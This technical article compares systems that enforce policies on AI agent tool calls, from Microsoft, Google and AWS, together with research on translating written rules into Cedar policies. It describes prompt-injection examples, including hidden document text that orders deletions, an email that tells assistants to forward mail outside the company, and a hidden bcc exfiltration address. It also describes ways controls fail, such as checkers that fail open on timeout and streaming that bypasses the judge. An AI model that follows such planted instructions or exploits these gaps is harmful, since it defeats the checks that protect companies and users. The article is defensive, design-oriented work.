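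Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* can use labels to restrict what an agent does after it reads unreleased results. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack token that is safe for posting a meeting summary until the agent has read a confidential document. The application records the labels of everything the agent reads and includes them in the snapshot. A policy can then deny outside email once those labels include "unreleased". ACS also lets a verdict attach labels to whatever the agent produces. If the agent saves a summary and the application stores the label with it, the restriction still applies when the summary is used in a new conversation, which isn't possible with a session history in AgentCore.

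A policy can also use evidence from a classifier or another language model. ACS is deterministic only in that the same evidence leads to the same verdict, so the guarantee does not cover the model that produced the evidence.

| Test rule | Toolkit's YAML rules | ACS with Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Yes, if the application validates the amount first | Yes |
| Share sales | Only if the application does the matching | Yes, given a list of approvals |
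| Daily transfers | Only if the application computes the total | Yes, given the day's total and a way to reserve amounts |
| Unreleased results | Recipient and known phrases | Recipient, known phrases and document labels |

Both formats were still in preview in these documents. A company starting now would do better to write its rules in Rego or Cedar under ACS, because the YAML rules are weaker and Microsoft is replacing the layer they belong to.

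### The 26.67% and 0% results

Microsoft supports its case for the toolkit partly with an internal test in which prompt-only safety rules had a 26.67% violation rate. The test used 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones, which together covered the ten risk categories for agents published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. The rate probably means 12 of the 45 adversarial prompts, since Microsoft says that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, although 16 of all 60 prompts would give the same percentage.

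According to PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*, the rate on the same scenarios was 0% with the toolkit. PolicyLayer argues that this should settle whether deterministic policies are worth the engineering effort.

The result of zero violations is much weaker evidence than it looks. A deterministic rule that denies shell commands denies them every time. If people write the rules with the test scenarios in view, and the test counts a violation whenever a forbidden action runs, the result will be zero unless the software has a bug. Such a test confirms that the engine works, but it can't measure how often a company's own policy would miss an attack nobody had anticipated.

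Even if the 45 adversarial prompts were a random sample of real attacks, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 6%.

An engine that refused everything would also score zero. The 15 valid prompts could have tested for this, but Microsoft's post gives no separate result for them. The omission matters because a policy can easily block legitimate work, as the airline baggage check did. The 26.67% is more informative than the zero because the test's design did not fix it in advance.

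### Copilot Studio's external check

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's hosted service for building agents with little or no code. A company can connect its agents to an outside checker, which Microsoft calls an external threat detection system. The checker can be the company's own program, Microsoft Defender or another vendor's product. Copilot Studio uses the checker only for agents in which a language model chooses the tools, and skips it for older "classic" agents.

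Each time an agent is about to use a tool, Copilot Studio sends the checker a request that includes the value of every argument. According to Microsoft's developer guide, the request also contains the tool's name and description, the recent conversation, the outputs of recent tools, the model's reason for choosing the tool and the user's ID. In the guide's example, a user asks the agent to email a customer, and the call has the right address in the "to" field but `hacker@evil.com` in the "bcc" field. The checker can see both addresses and block the call.

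The checker can only allow or block. If it blocks, the agent stops and tells the user that the message was blocked. An agent on AgentCore can instead read the refusal and try something else. Stopping is safer if someone is attacking the agent, but it is unhelpful if Dana's agent proposed a $510 refund and could have asked her to lower it.

A company could enforce the refund rule by running Cedar or OPA in its own checker. The tool's arguments include the amount. The request has Dana's ID but not her role, so the checker has to look the role up. For share sales and transfers, the checker should keep its own records, because Copilot Studio sends only recent tool outputs, which may not go back far enough. Pangea, a security vendor with a product for this interface, notes that Copilot Studio calls the checker before a tool runs but not afterwards. When the checker allows a transfer, it doesn't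 yet know whether the transfer will succeed, so a cautious total would count every attempt it allows.

Defender takes less work. According to Microsoft (2026), it evaluates the intent and destination of each action in real time, which may well catch the hidden "bcc" address. But it can't guarantee that no refund exceeds $500. The company has to write its own rule for that.

### When the checker is late

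The checker has one second to answer. Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) reported that the agent proceeds if the checker doesn't respond, and Microsoft's developer guide gives the same rule for answers that take longer than 1,000 milliseconds. An overloaded checker would therefore let refunds of any size through, and the user would see no sign of a problem.

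Microsoft's administrator guide, in a copy from February 2026, describes a setting that controls what happens if the checker is late or returns an error. By default the agent continues, but the administrator can choose to block the query instead. However, a note on the same page, which doesn't mention the setting, states that the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second. According to Pangea's documentation, Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the administrator chose, which is probably right. A company should select the blocking option and then test it with a checker that waits two seconds before responding.

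The one-second limit also restricts what the checker can do. It should easily have time to evaluate a Cedar policy and look up a role, but it may not have time to ask a language model whether an email reveals financial results. By default, the tool call is allowed if the checker doesn't answer in time.

### Foundry, API Management and Agent 365

Foundry Agent Service hosts agents that developers build in code. Help Net Security reports that the Agent Governance Toolkit can run there as middleware. The developer determines what it checks. A hook that passes the tool's arguments can enforce the $500 limit, but the tutorial's setup for Agent Framework cannot. Copilot Studio's one-second limit does not apply to a rule that runs inside the agent's program, because the agent does not wait for an outside checker.

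Azure API Management is Microsoft's general gateway for web APIs. Its policies can run short expressions on a request, including the body, which contains an MCP call's arguments. A policy could therefore enforce a $500 limit in principle, but this would take custom code rather than a ready-made rule for agents. If the policy asks another service for the decision, its author has to make sure a timeout blocks the MCP call.

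Agent 365 is Microsoft's service for registering, monitoring and managing a company's agents. Registering an agent does not in itself limit what it can refund. Before relying on either product for the refund rule, a company should test it with a $900 refund, once with every part working and once with any outside checker switched off.

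## Policies that ask a model to judge the call

The fourth test rule forbids emailing unreleased financial results outside the company. Comparing fields can't determine whether "we finished well ahead of spring" reveals the quarter's revenue. Google and AWS now let a policy depend on a model's judgment of a call. Such a policy can catch a paraphrase, but it may allow a call once and refuse the same call later.

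### What a list of domains stops

The simplest deterministic substitute is a list of allowed recipient domains. Suppose a company will publish its results on Thursday, and its agent may send email only to `@example.com`:

| Email | Should it go? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Results to the finance controller on Tuesday | Yes | Allow |
| Results to an outside investor on Tuesday | No | Deny |
| A paraphrase of the results to the same investor | No | Deny |
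| A lunch invitation to a client | Yes | Deny |
| The published results to a journalist on Friday | Yes | Deny |

The list stops both leaks, whatever the wording, and blocks two harmless emails. That hardly matters if the agent only writes internal reports, but the list makes an agent that answers customers useless. Adding a client's domain to the list lets the lunch invitation through, but it also lets the results go to that client.

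Rules based on document labels block fewer emails, but they miss a figure that a user types into the chat. A company that wants to catch emails that contain such a figure and still send harmless ones needs a check that reads the text.

### Google's plain-language rules

Google's Semantic governance policies were in preview as of November 2026. An administrator writes a rule in English, up to 5,000 characters long, and applies it to one tool or to all of an agent's tools. Google Cloud gives the example "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less." Google doesn't translate the rule into a policy language. A language model reads it again for every call, in these steps:

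1. The agent sends the conversation to its own model, which responds with a proposed tool call.
2. Agent Gateway intercepts the response on its way back to the agent and looks up the rules for that agent.
3. The gateway sends the proposed call, the rules and the conversation to the policy engine, where a second model judges the call.
4. If the call passes, the response reaches the agent unchanged. If it fails, the engine replaces the response with a denial message.

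The agent therefore never receives a denied call. Google's access rules apply later, when the agent sends a call to the tool, even if the judge has approved it.

The denial message has the same format as an ordinary response from the agent's model, so the agent can explain the refusal to the user. By default, the message includes the judge's reason, which may reveal more about the rule than the company wants. An administrator can supply a fixed message instead, according to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*.

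The judge makes two checks, and a call must pass both. The first compares the call with the company's rules. The second compares it with what the user asked for, and works even if the company has written no rules. If a user asks for a summary of her calendar and the model proposes sending an email, the second check should stop it.

Vague requests make the intent check harder. In another of Google's examples, Jordan tells an agent to read his new emails each morning and "process what you can". Sasha then sends an email instructing any assistant to forward all incoming mail to an outside address. Forwarding is arguably a way of processing email, so the judge has to infer what Jordan wanted. Administrators can turn the intent check off and rely on the rules alone, which may suit agents that run on a schedule without a user's request.

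### The finance agent's three calls

Google's main example is close to the fourth test rule. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule keeps quarterly results inside the company, at `@example.com` addresses, until the company publishes them, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester’s seniority". The agent's model proposes three calls:

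| Proposed call | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the controller | Allow | The recipient is inside the company |
| Email them to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address | Deny | The call breaks the rule |
| Delete the drafts in a Forecasts folder, as hidden text in a planning document instructs | Deny | The user didn't ask for it |

A list of domains would have produced the same decisions for both emails. The example would show the advantage of a model judge only if it included an email for which the list produces the wrong decision, such as the lunch invitation.

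The deletion is a better reason to use the judge. A fixed rule could forbid all deletions, but the team presumably gave the agent that tool because they sometimes want drafts deleted. A wanted deletion differs from an unwanted one only in whether the user asked for it, and a rule about the tool's name and arguments can't detect that.

The rule's wording also shows a weakness of model judges. It has to exclude arguments about confidentiality agreements, urgency and rank because a language model might accept them, while a check that only compares domains needs no such clause.

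### Facts, wording and varying verdicts

The judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies. It doesn't look up the earnings date in the company's calendar, so Google advises putting such facts in the agent's system instructions. Someone then has to update the date every quarter. If the date is wrong, the judge may approve a leak even when its reasoning is otherwise sound.

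The same limit applies to confidential files. If only the company's records mark a report as confidential, as in Wu and Gong's tests, the judge has to guess from the content.

Google Cloud advises administrators to state exact limits and avoid phrases such as "Try to avoid", because such wording affects the judging model. A rule for one tool should not contradict a rule for the whole agent, for example by setting a different dollar limit. Cedar resolves conflicts between policies with a fixed rule, but here the judging model has to resolve them.

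Help Net Security quotes a warning from Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google: "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." She recommends doing a dry run before enforcing the policies and using them alongside other controls.

A dry run logs the judge's verdict and reason for every call. The dry-run setting is on the gateway's link to the policy engine, so it covers all the semantic policies on that link. An administrator can read the log, find calls the judge got wrong and reword the rules.

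One correct verdict from a model judge in a dry run is weak evidence, because its next verdict on the same call may differ. If the judge wrongly allowed a particular email one time in twenty, twenty trials would show no mistakes about 36% of the time. The most dangerous calls should be tested many times, in several wordings.

Google's setup example takes the safer option of blocking calls if the policy engine is unavailable. But the engine doesn't support streaming, in which a model sends its response piece by piece. Google Cloud warns that a streamed response produces either no verdict or an error. A developer who turns on streaming to make an agent feel faster could therefore remove the check without changing any policy. The developer could detect this by sending a call that should fail the check and looking for its verdict in the log.

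The access rules on Google's gateway can't test amounts, so a semantic policy is the easiest way to set a dollar limit there, but it is a poor choice for the $500 refund limit. Comparing two numbers needs no judgment, and a custom authorization extension can do it the same way every time.

### Model Armor

Google's other content check is Model Armor, a set of filters for prompt injection, harmful content and leaks of sensitive data. On an outgoing gateway, it scans what the agent sends to tools and what comes back. On an incoming gateway, it scans users' prompts. Google Cloud doesn't allow Model Armor and semantic policies on the same incoming gateway.

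Model Armor checks for general kinds of dangerous content, not breaches of one company's rules. Google describes the sensitive data it covers as personal and health information. A sentence about quarterly revenue contains neither, so Model Armor is unlikely to enforce the fourth test rule. It is more useful against the hidden text in the planning document, which Model Armor might catch before it reaches the agent's model.

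### Guardrail scores in AgentCore policies

AWS combines a model's judgment with a fixed rule. Since 17 June 2026, AgentCore policies have been able to use Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's content filters, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced. The feature was available in five Regions at launch. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) lists three groups of checks:

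| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Content filter | Hate, violence, sexual content, insults, misconduct |
| Prompt attack | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, attempts to extract the system prompt |
| Sensitive information | Personal data such as email addresses and phone numbers |

The last group also covers passwords and AWS access keys, according to *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026). No group covers topics that the company defines itself, so a policy author can't ask whether an email reveals unreleased results.

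A policy can, however, stop an agent from emailing a password. Adapted from a policy that Jinno tested, it could read:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTarget___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::SensitiveInformation(
    ["PASSWORD"], [context.input.body]
  ).maxConfidenceScore().greaterThan(decimal("0.5"))
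};
```

When the agent tries to send an email, the policy engine passes the body to Guardrails, which returns a confidence score from 0 to 1 that the text contains a password. The engine compares the score with 0.5. If the score is higher, the `forbid` matches and the gateway refuses the call.

The comparison and the way permits and forbids combine are deterministic, so a score of 0.6 always blocks the email and a score of 0.4 never does. But the score for the same text can change. Jinno sent the same threat in Japanese four times under a policy against violent content, and the gateway blocked it three times. He suspects the score was moving around the threshold of 0.2. The gateway blocked an English threat on all three attempts.

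The same request and policy led to different decisions, so the process as a whole was not deterministic. AWS advertises "deterministic enforcement" for AgentCore Policy, but when a policy uses Guardrails, that description applies only to what happens after the policy engine receives the score.

Writing the check as a `forbid` limits the harm from a bad score. A score that is too high blocks a legitimate email, and one that is too low fails to block an email that it should, but neither can permit a call that the other policies refuse. If a `permit` depended on the score, a low score could grant access to a tool.

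A policy can also combine a guardrail score with a fixed condition. For example, it could forbid an email only if the recipient is outside the company and the score shows that the body appears to contain a password. An error in the score would then never affect internal mail.

### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold blocks more legitimate calls but misses fewer harmful ones. The command-line tool that Jinno used sets the threshold for violent content to 0.2 by default, while AWS's guide to log-only mode starts at 0.7 for the same check. A team that accepts the tool's default may get a much stricter policy than it expects.

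AWS recommends collecting scores from real traffic in log-only mode for days or weeks. The team then labels a sample of calls with high, middling and low scores as harmless or harmful, and picks the threshold that best separates the two groups. This is a good way to measure how often the policy blocks harmless calls. But ordinary traffic may contain no attacks, so the team has to add test attacks to measure how many the policy misses.

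If the gateway can't complete a guardrail check, it refuses the call. When Jinno used a single policy for two model services, it worked for one but blocked every request to the other, even harmless ones, with an error about a missing attribute. Writing a separate policy for each service fixed the problem. Every guardrail policy must also name the actions it covers, so a company can't protect a whole gateway with one general rule.

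### Checking what comes back

AgentCore can check outputs as well as inputs. A policy for outputs uses `suppressOutput` instead of `permit` or `forbid`, and the gateway withholds any response whose score is above the threshold. Jinno used this to block replies that contained an email address.

This check runs after the tool has finished. It can keep a confidential document or a hidden instruction from reaching the agent, but it can't recall an email the tool has already sent. For the fourth test rule, only a check on the input can prevent the leak.

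Output checks also conflict with streaming, since the gateway needs the whole response before scoring it. In Jinno's tests, one model service delivered nothing for about ten seconds and then everything at once. Another service and a streaming agent returned errors. Deleting the policy didn't restore normal streaming. Jinno had to switch the engine to log-only mode or replace it, so it makes sense to try this feature on a separate engine first.

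### Logic rules and a model on the same facts

Few studies compare the decisions that fixed rules and a language model make from the same evidence. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) did this in *ToolGuardian* with 16 tools, eight harmless and eight malicious. The malicious tools kept the descriptions and visible functions of real open-source tools but secretly did things like sending documents to a remote server.

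The researchers turned evidence about each tool into structured facts, such as that it reads files or uses the network. Three evaluators then received the same facts:

- a set of logic rules in Answer Set Programming, a language in which a solver works out what follows from facts and rules
- ordinary Python code with risk scores and thresholds
- gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, with written instructions.

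In the first test, each evaluator decided whether to admit a tool before anyone used it. The researchers added evidence in four stages. Each cell gives the number of malicious tools rejected, out of eight, and then the number of harmless tools rejected, also out of eight:

| Evidence | Logic rules | Python code | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Plus system calls | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
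| Plus effects in a trial run | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Plus source code | 7, 2 | 8, 5 | 7, 2 |

With little evidence, the logic rules rejected too many tools and the model rejected none, although it warned about five malicious ones. With better evidence, they performed equally well. More evidence did not always help, because the source code showed powerful functions in harmless administrative tools, and all three evaluators rejected some of these tools.

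The second test is closer to what a gateway does. The three evaluators had to allow or block 20 scenarios, 12 with a single tool call and eight with several steps, such as reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside service. All three made the right decision in every scenario. The researchers wrote the scenarios and the rules together, and they treat the result as evidence that the software carries out its rules, not that the rules would cover real traffic.

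They then removed part of the guidance. Without its rules on combinations of steps, the Python code allowed four unsafe scenarios and blocked no safe ones. Without its explicit rules and table of risky combinations, the language model allowed one unsafe scenario and blocked four safe ones.

The model was 75% accurate, but the published scores imply that only six of the 20 scenarios were safe, so an evaluator that blocked everything would have scored 70%. The model caught nearly all the unsafe scenarios without a rule for each, but it also blocked four of the six safe ones.

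The study leaves out one of the main risks of model judges. Its model received tidy facts from a trusted program, whereas a judge of outgoing email has to read text that an attacker may have written.

### When to use each

Fixed rules fail on cases nobody anticipated, as the Python code did without its rules on combinations of steps. But an auditor can find the gap by reading the rules, and it stays closed once someone fixes it.

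A model judge can handle cases that its rule doesn't spell out, so it suits the fourth test rule. Its mistakes are harder to predict. It may block the lunch invitation or miss a clever paraphrase, and rewording the rule to fix one error may cause another.

The judge can also read the text that misled the agent, and it is open to prompt injection, which AWS treats as a weakness of language models in general. Suppose a planning document falsely says that the company published its results this morning. The agent treats this as true and drafts an email to an investor. If the statement is in the conversation or the email, the judge may accept it too. The attack is probably harder with a judge, because the attacker has to fool two models and the judge has a narrower task and explicit instructions. It could still succeed, whereas a domain list would stop it every time.

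Suppose an agent sends 10,000 outside emails a month, and ten contain unreleased results. A domain list blocks all 10,000, including the 9,990 harmless ones. A judge that misses 10% of leaks and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless emails stops nine leaks and blocks about 200 harmless emails. The judge is clearly better for a sales team. But for the few people who have the results before publication, one leak may be worse than thousands of blocked emails, and the list is the better choice.

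A company can use both. For the fourth test rule, a sensible arrangement would be:

- Let the agent send email inside the company without a judge.
- Refuse all outside email from agents that handle results, and from any session that has read a file labeled "unreleased".
- Ask a model to judge the remaining outside email, and give it the power only to refuse.

The judge might then catch the revenue figure that a user typed into the chat, which labels miss. Even if an attacker fools the judge, the agent can send only email that the fixed rules allow. The judge adds a delay and uses tokens on every call (1,859 in Google's sample log entry), so limiting it to outside email also saves time and money.

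## Turning written requirements into policies

AWS uses a model once to translate an English requirement into a Cedar or Dogwood policy, which the gateway then enforces without the model. Google's semantic policies stay in English, and a model interprets them again for every call. A translation mistake is easier to catch than a model's mistake in judging a call, because somebody can read the policy before it takes effect. If nobody catches the mistake, the gateway applies the faulty policy to every call.

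In December 2025, Amazon introduced a feature for writing policies in plain English, and its example was a rule that blocks refunds above $1,000. AWS made the feature generally available with the rest of AgentCore Policy in March 2026.

### From an English sentence to Cedar

Suppose an administrator types a version of the first test rule: "Users with role support may issue refunds of up to $500." She needs a gateway and a policy engine first, because the service takes the names of tools and parameters from the gateway. It then works in three steps, as AWS describes:

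1. A language model drafts the Cedar policy.
2. Cedar compares the draft with the gateway's schema. A draft that names a tool the gateway doesn't have, or a parameter the tool doesn't have, fails.
3. Cedar Analysis, a program that reasons about policies mathematically, looks for drafts that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions.

The service uses any errors to correct the draft. AWS says that this feedback significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures. The administrator then reviews the results, which the service deletes after seven days unless she creates policies from them, according to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*.

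AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises writing sentences that state who may do what, and when. "Allow transfers when the amount is reasonable" has no number to test. A rule of the form "A or B and C" is ambiguous. For example, if a rule allows a refund when the user is a manager or is support staff and the refund is under $500, the limit may or may not apply to managers. AWS recommends adding brackets to group the conditions.

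Precise English can still produce a bad policy. AWS recommends phrasings such as "when the email contains @example.com", but a literal translation would also match `bob@example.com.attacker.net`. The refund sentence above has a similar gap. It translates naturally to `context.input.amount <= 500`, which would pass all three steps but permits a refund of minus $100.

### How Cedar Analysis finds a conflict

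Cedar Analysis turns a policy into a formula whose unknowns are the facts in a request, such as the customer's tier and the amount. A solver then either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. This covers every possible request, which no set of tests can do.

In one of AWS's examples, a policy permits a refund if the customer's tier is Gold *and* Platinum. No tier is both, so the policy never permits anything. The condition should use "or". Another policy permits a bulk discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which is true of every order.

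Conflicts between policies are harder to see. Simplified, AWS's example has these two:

```
permit a refund if  tier = Gold                and  amount < 100
forbid a refund if  tier = Gold or Platinum    and  amount < 500
```

Together, the two policies deny Gold customers every refund, although each looks reasonable by itself. A refund passes only if the permit policy matches and the forbid policy doesn't, so the amount would have to be both below $100 and at least $500. At $60 both policies match, and the forbid overrides the permit. At $300 only the forbid matches. At $700 neither matches, so the engine denies the refund by default.

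The solver can prove that the permit has no effect, but it can't determine which policy is wrong. The author may have meant to forbid refunds *above* $500, or to forbid small refunds only for Platinum customers.

AgentCore runs this analysis on the whole set when an administrator attaches policies to a gateway. If it finds such an error, the operation fails and returns a description of the problem. AWS's authoring guide shows a command for creating a single temporal policy that uses a validation mode called `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`. The emergency shutdown policy denies everything on purpose, so a strict setting like this might reject it, which is another reason to try creating it before an emergency.

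### An edit that looks stricter

Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a company permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition to the `unless` clause, so the exception applies only to orders that include limited-edition products and have more than 200 items.

Adding a condition looks like tightening the rule. But the `unless` clause takes permission away, so making it harder to satisfy permits more orders:

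| Order | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 73 ordinary items | Allow | Allow |
| 30 limited-edition items | Deny | Deny |
| 73 limited-edition items | Deny | Allow |
| 250 limited-edition items | Deny | Deny |

The analysis reports the new version as "more permissive" for bulk discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, which the edit didn't touch. A reviewer who expected a stricter rule would know at once that something was wrong. AWS offers the comparison as an open-source command-line tool, so a company can run it on every proposed change.

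### What the proofs leave open

These proofs compare a policy with another policy or with a general property, such as "permits something", but not with the English requirement. For a requirement of "$500 or less", AWS prints the policy `amount < 500`, which wrongly excludes a refund of exactly $500. The analysis doesn't flag this error because the policy fits the schema, permits some refunds and refuses others. It would also miss a limit of $5,000 typed by mistake.

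To prove that a policy means what a company intended, someone has to write a second formal statement of that intention. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) uses an automated pipeline to write these statements for thousands of invented requirements, then measures how often models translate the requirements into policies correctly.

Each requirement has a verification plan, a set of checks against reference policies. Let A(P) be the set of requests that a policy P allows, R a reference policy, and D the requests that a check covers. There are three kinds of check:

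- **Ceiling:** A(P) ∩ D ⊆ A(R), so P allows nothing that R refuses.
- **Floor:** A(R) ∩ D ⊆ A(P), so P allows everything that R allows.
- **Liveness:** A(P) ∩ A(R) ∩ D is not empty, so P allows at least one request that R allows.

For the refund rule, a ceiling check would catch the negative refund. A floor check would catch `amount < 500`, and the solver could return a refund of exactly $500 as the counterexample.

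### Valid policies that are wrong

The test had 375 requirements, and each model got one attempt at each. A policy counted as correct only if it passed every check in the plan:

| Model | Valid Cedar | Correct policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.87% | 33.60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.00% | 30.67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 45.07% | 2.67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on verified policies | 99.20% | 42.93% |
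| Qwen3.5-9B, with RAISE | 99.20% | 46.93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with RAISE | 99.73% | 48.00% |

The two frontier models almost always wrote valid Cedar, but about two-thirds of their policies were wrong. A schema check would have accepted nearly all of the wrong policies. The scoring is strict, though, and the models' policies passed 71% to 73% of the checks on average.

In one requirement, finance managers may make payments only in business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the corporate network. A model might write the exception as a separate permit:

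```
permit(...) when { business_hours && invoice_approved };
permit(...) when { business_hours_not_checked_here && on_corporate_network };
```

Without the placeholder, the second policy simply permits any payment from the corporate network, including one at midnight. The exception was meant to lift only the need for an approved invoice. A correct version keeps it inside the restriction on hours:

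```
permit(...) when {
  business_hours && (invoice_approved || on_corporate_network)
};
```

RAISE trains small open models to avoid such errors. It first trains them on 4,386 verified policies. The models then make eight attempts at each of 1,039 further requirements, with a reward for correct policies. If all eight attempts fail, a pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from, so RAISE adds one of the failed checks to the prompt, with a counterexample if there is one, and the model tries again. RAISE then trains the model to write the successful policy without the hint.

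Hints also help a model that is already trained. When Zhou and colleagues showed the smaller model its failed checks and counterexamples, the share of correct policies rose from 42.93% to 64.00%. Telling it only that it had failed raised the share by two points. This supports AWS's use of feedback, but the hints came from a plan that describes the intended rule. AgentCore's loop checks for general faults, so its feedback probably helps less in making a policy match the intended rule.

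The error rates may not apply to a carefully worded refund limit. The same pipeline wrote the training and test plans, and people and models reviewed only a sample of them. Where a requirement was ambiguous, the trained models may have learned the pipeline's reading, while the frontier models had to guess. The two RAISE models scored 43.44% and 52.49% on 221 requirements from an independent collection. The researchers didn't test the frontier models on these.

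Training on one organization's rules helped much more. With a fixed set of six actions, a small model went from 20 correct policies out of 256 to 243 after training on 1,024 verified examples, though few companies have that many verified policies.

No agent ran under these policies, so the study doesn't measure how many violations they would stop or how much legitimate work they would block.

### Dogwood policies from a written procedure

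Amazon Bedrock AgentCore can now also translate English requirements into Dogwood policies. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted, describes how the service splits a document into single rules, sets aside those that Dogwood can't express, translates the rest, and checks each policy with Dogwood's compiler. If the compiler rejects a policy, the service uses the error messages to try again, a limited number of times.

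The rules that the service sets aside are as useful as the policies, because they show what the gateway won't enforce. AWS gives four kinds of example:

- "Exercise sound professional judgment" has no condition to test.
- Removing a Social Security number from a note changes the call, and a policy can only allow or deny it.
- A ban on wire transfers on bank holidays needs a calendar that Dogwood lacks.
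- A daily cap across a customer's sessions needs history that a policy can't read.

The third test rule, the daily transfer limit, should be set aside if it is meant to cover all of a user's conversations. The fourth should be set aside too, because neither a field nor a guardrail check can identify unreleased results. Turning it into a search for the phrase "quarterly results" would be worse than rejecting it, because the company would think it had a working rule.

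AWS advises authors to state the time window, whose calls count, and whether a rule applies to attempted or successful calls. The authoring post counts refused calls as attempts, but the developer guide says a request event records an authorized call.

The choice between permit and forbid is also worth checking. In AWS's example, a bank forbids transfers unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for the same account in the past 15 minutes. The service translated this prohibition into a permit with a temporal condition. A broader permit added later would bypass that condition, just as it would bypass a refund limit written as a permit.

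An ordinary permit for transfers, combined with a `forbid` that has an `unless temporal` clause, would keep the check in place. AWS uses that form for another of the bank's rules, which requires a supervisor to approve refunds above $500. Both translations are valid Dogwood, so the compiler accepts either.

The compiler checks only that a policy parses and that its names exist, and Cedar's mathematical analysis doesn't cover temporal conditions. AWS returns each policy next to its source sentence and leaves the document's owner to judge what the policy means. AWS publishes no accuracy figures for the service.

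### AWS Greenlight

AWS announced Greenlight at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* reports that it is in public preview, and ENTER.CO's *AWS Greenlight* reports that AWS has not published prices.

Greenlight uses a language model to draft policies from a company's procedures, security standards, operating instructions and logs of tool calls, according to Help Net Security. It then uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules and look for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. A developer starts the process by typing "govern my agent" in a coding assistant such as Kiro, Claude Code or Codex.

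Before a team accepts a change, Greenlight shows which recorded calls the change would block. If a company lowered its refund limit from $1,000 to $500, the team could see last month's refunds between those amounts and check whether they were legitimate. AgentCore's log-only mode provides similar information, but only after new calls come in. Replaying old calls is faster, but they can't include kinds of attack that haven't happened yet.

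Rules drafted from logs may permit actions that violate company policy, because the logs can include past violations. If support staff have been issuing $700 refunds against policy, a rule based on their calls may permit refunds of that size. The same can happen after deployment, when Greenlight proposes updates from recent activity. People have to approve these updates, and they should compare them with the written policy as well as the log.

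Greenlight deploys approved policies to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for running agents. Both enforce the policies outside the agent's program. Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations by default.

In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman says the service's logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. The claim about misinterpretation is too strong, because a language model drafts the rules and can misread a procedure before any proof begins. It is plausible that agents can't break a specified rule through calls that pass through the enforcement point.

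Shawn Bice, an AWS vice president, said Greenlight can check all combinations of an agent's actions "within a specified model", according to UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*, which cites Fortune. If that model omits a tool or describes it wrongly, the proof doesn't cover what the tool actually does.

Garman also argued that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps. The arithmetic is roughly right (0.999 to the power of 1,000 is 37%) if the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. But Greenlight can prevent only errors that break a rule, and a $50 refund to the wrong customer may not break one.

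None of these launch reports includes data on how often Greenlight drafts a correct rule, how many violations it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks. The companies named at the launch, including Delta Air Lines and LoanLogics, are either planning to use it or considering it.

### A policy that blocked almost every write

Replaying recorded calls is useful only if someone knows which calls should have passed. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) illustrate this in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, where they translated an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar. An earlier team had written the policy with the help of a language model and coded 23 of its rules by hand.

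Gemini 3 Pro wrote the Cedar policies from the rules, the agent's instructions and its tool definitions. Cedar's tools then checked them for syntax errors, unknown fields, conflicts and rules with no effect, with up to three retries. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked whether the policies matched the English rules. Claude Opus 4.7 also added constraints from the earlier team's code that weren't in the written policy.

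They replayed recorded runs through the result. The tools in these runs were either basic web requests, typed tools with named parameters, or typed tools with the earlier team's 23 rules:

| Tasks and tools | Runs blocked | Runs with a write blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, basic | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary, typed | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary, typed with 23 rules | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
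| Adversarial, basic | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial, typed | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial, typed with 23 rules | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues take the high rates as evidence that the Cedar policies cover more of the 88 rules than the hand-written code does. That may be true, but the policies also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that tried to change a record, almost as many as a single rule against all writes would have blocked.

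The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a write. If the recorded agents did neither, the policies were right to stop them. But if a hospital deployed these policies without changing the agent, the agent could hardly ever update a record.

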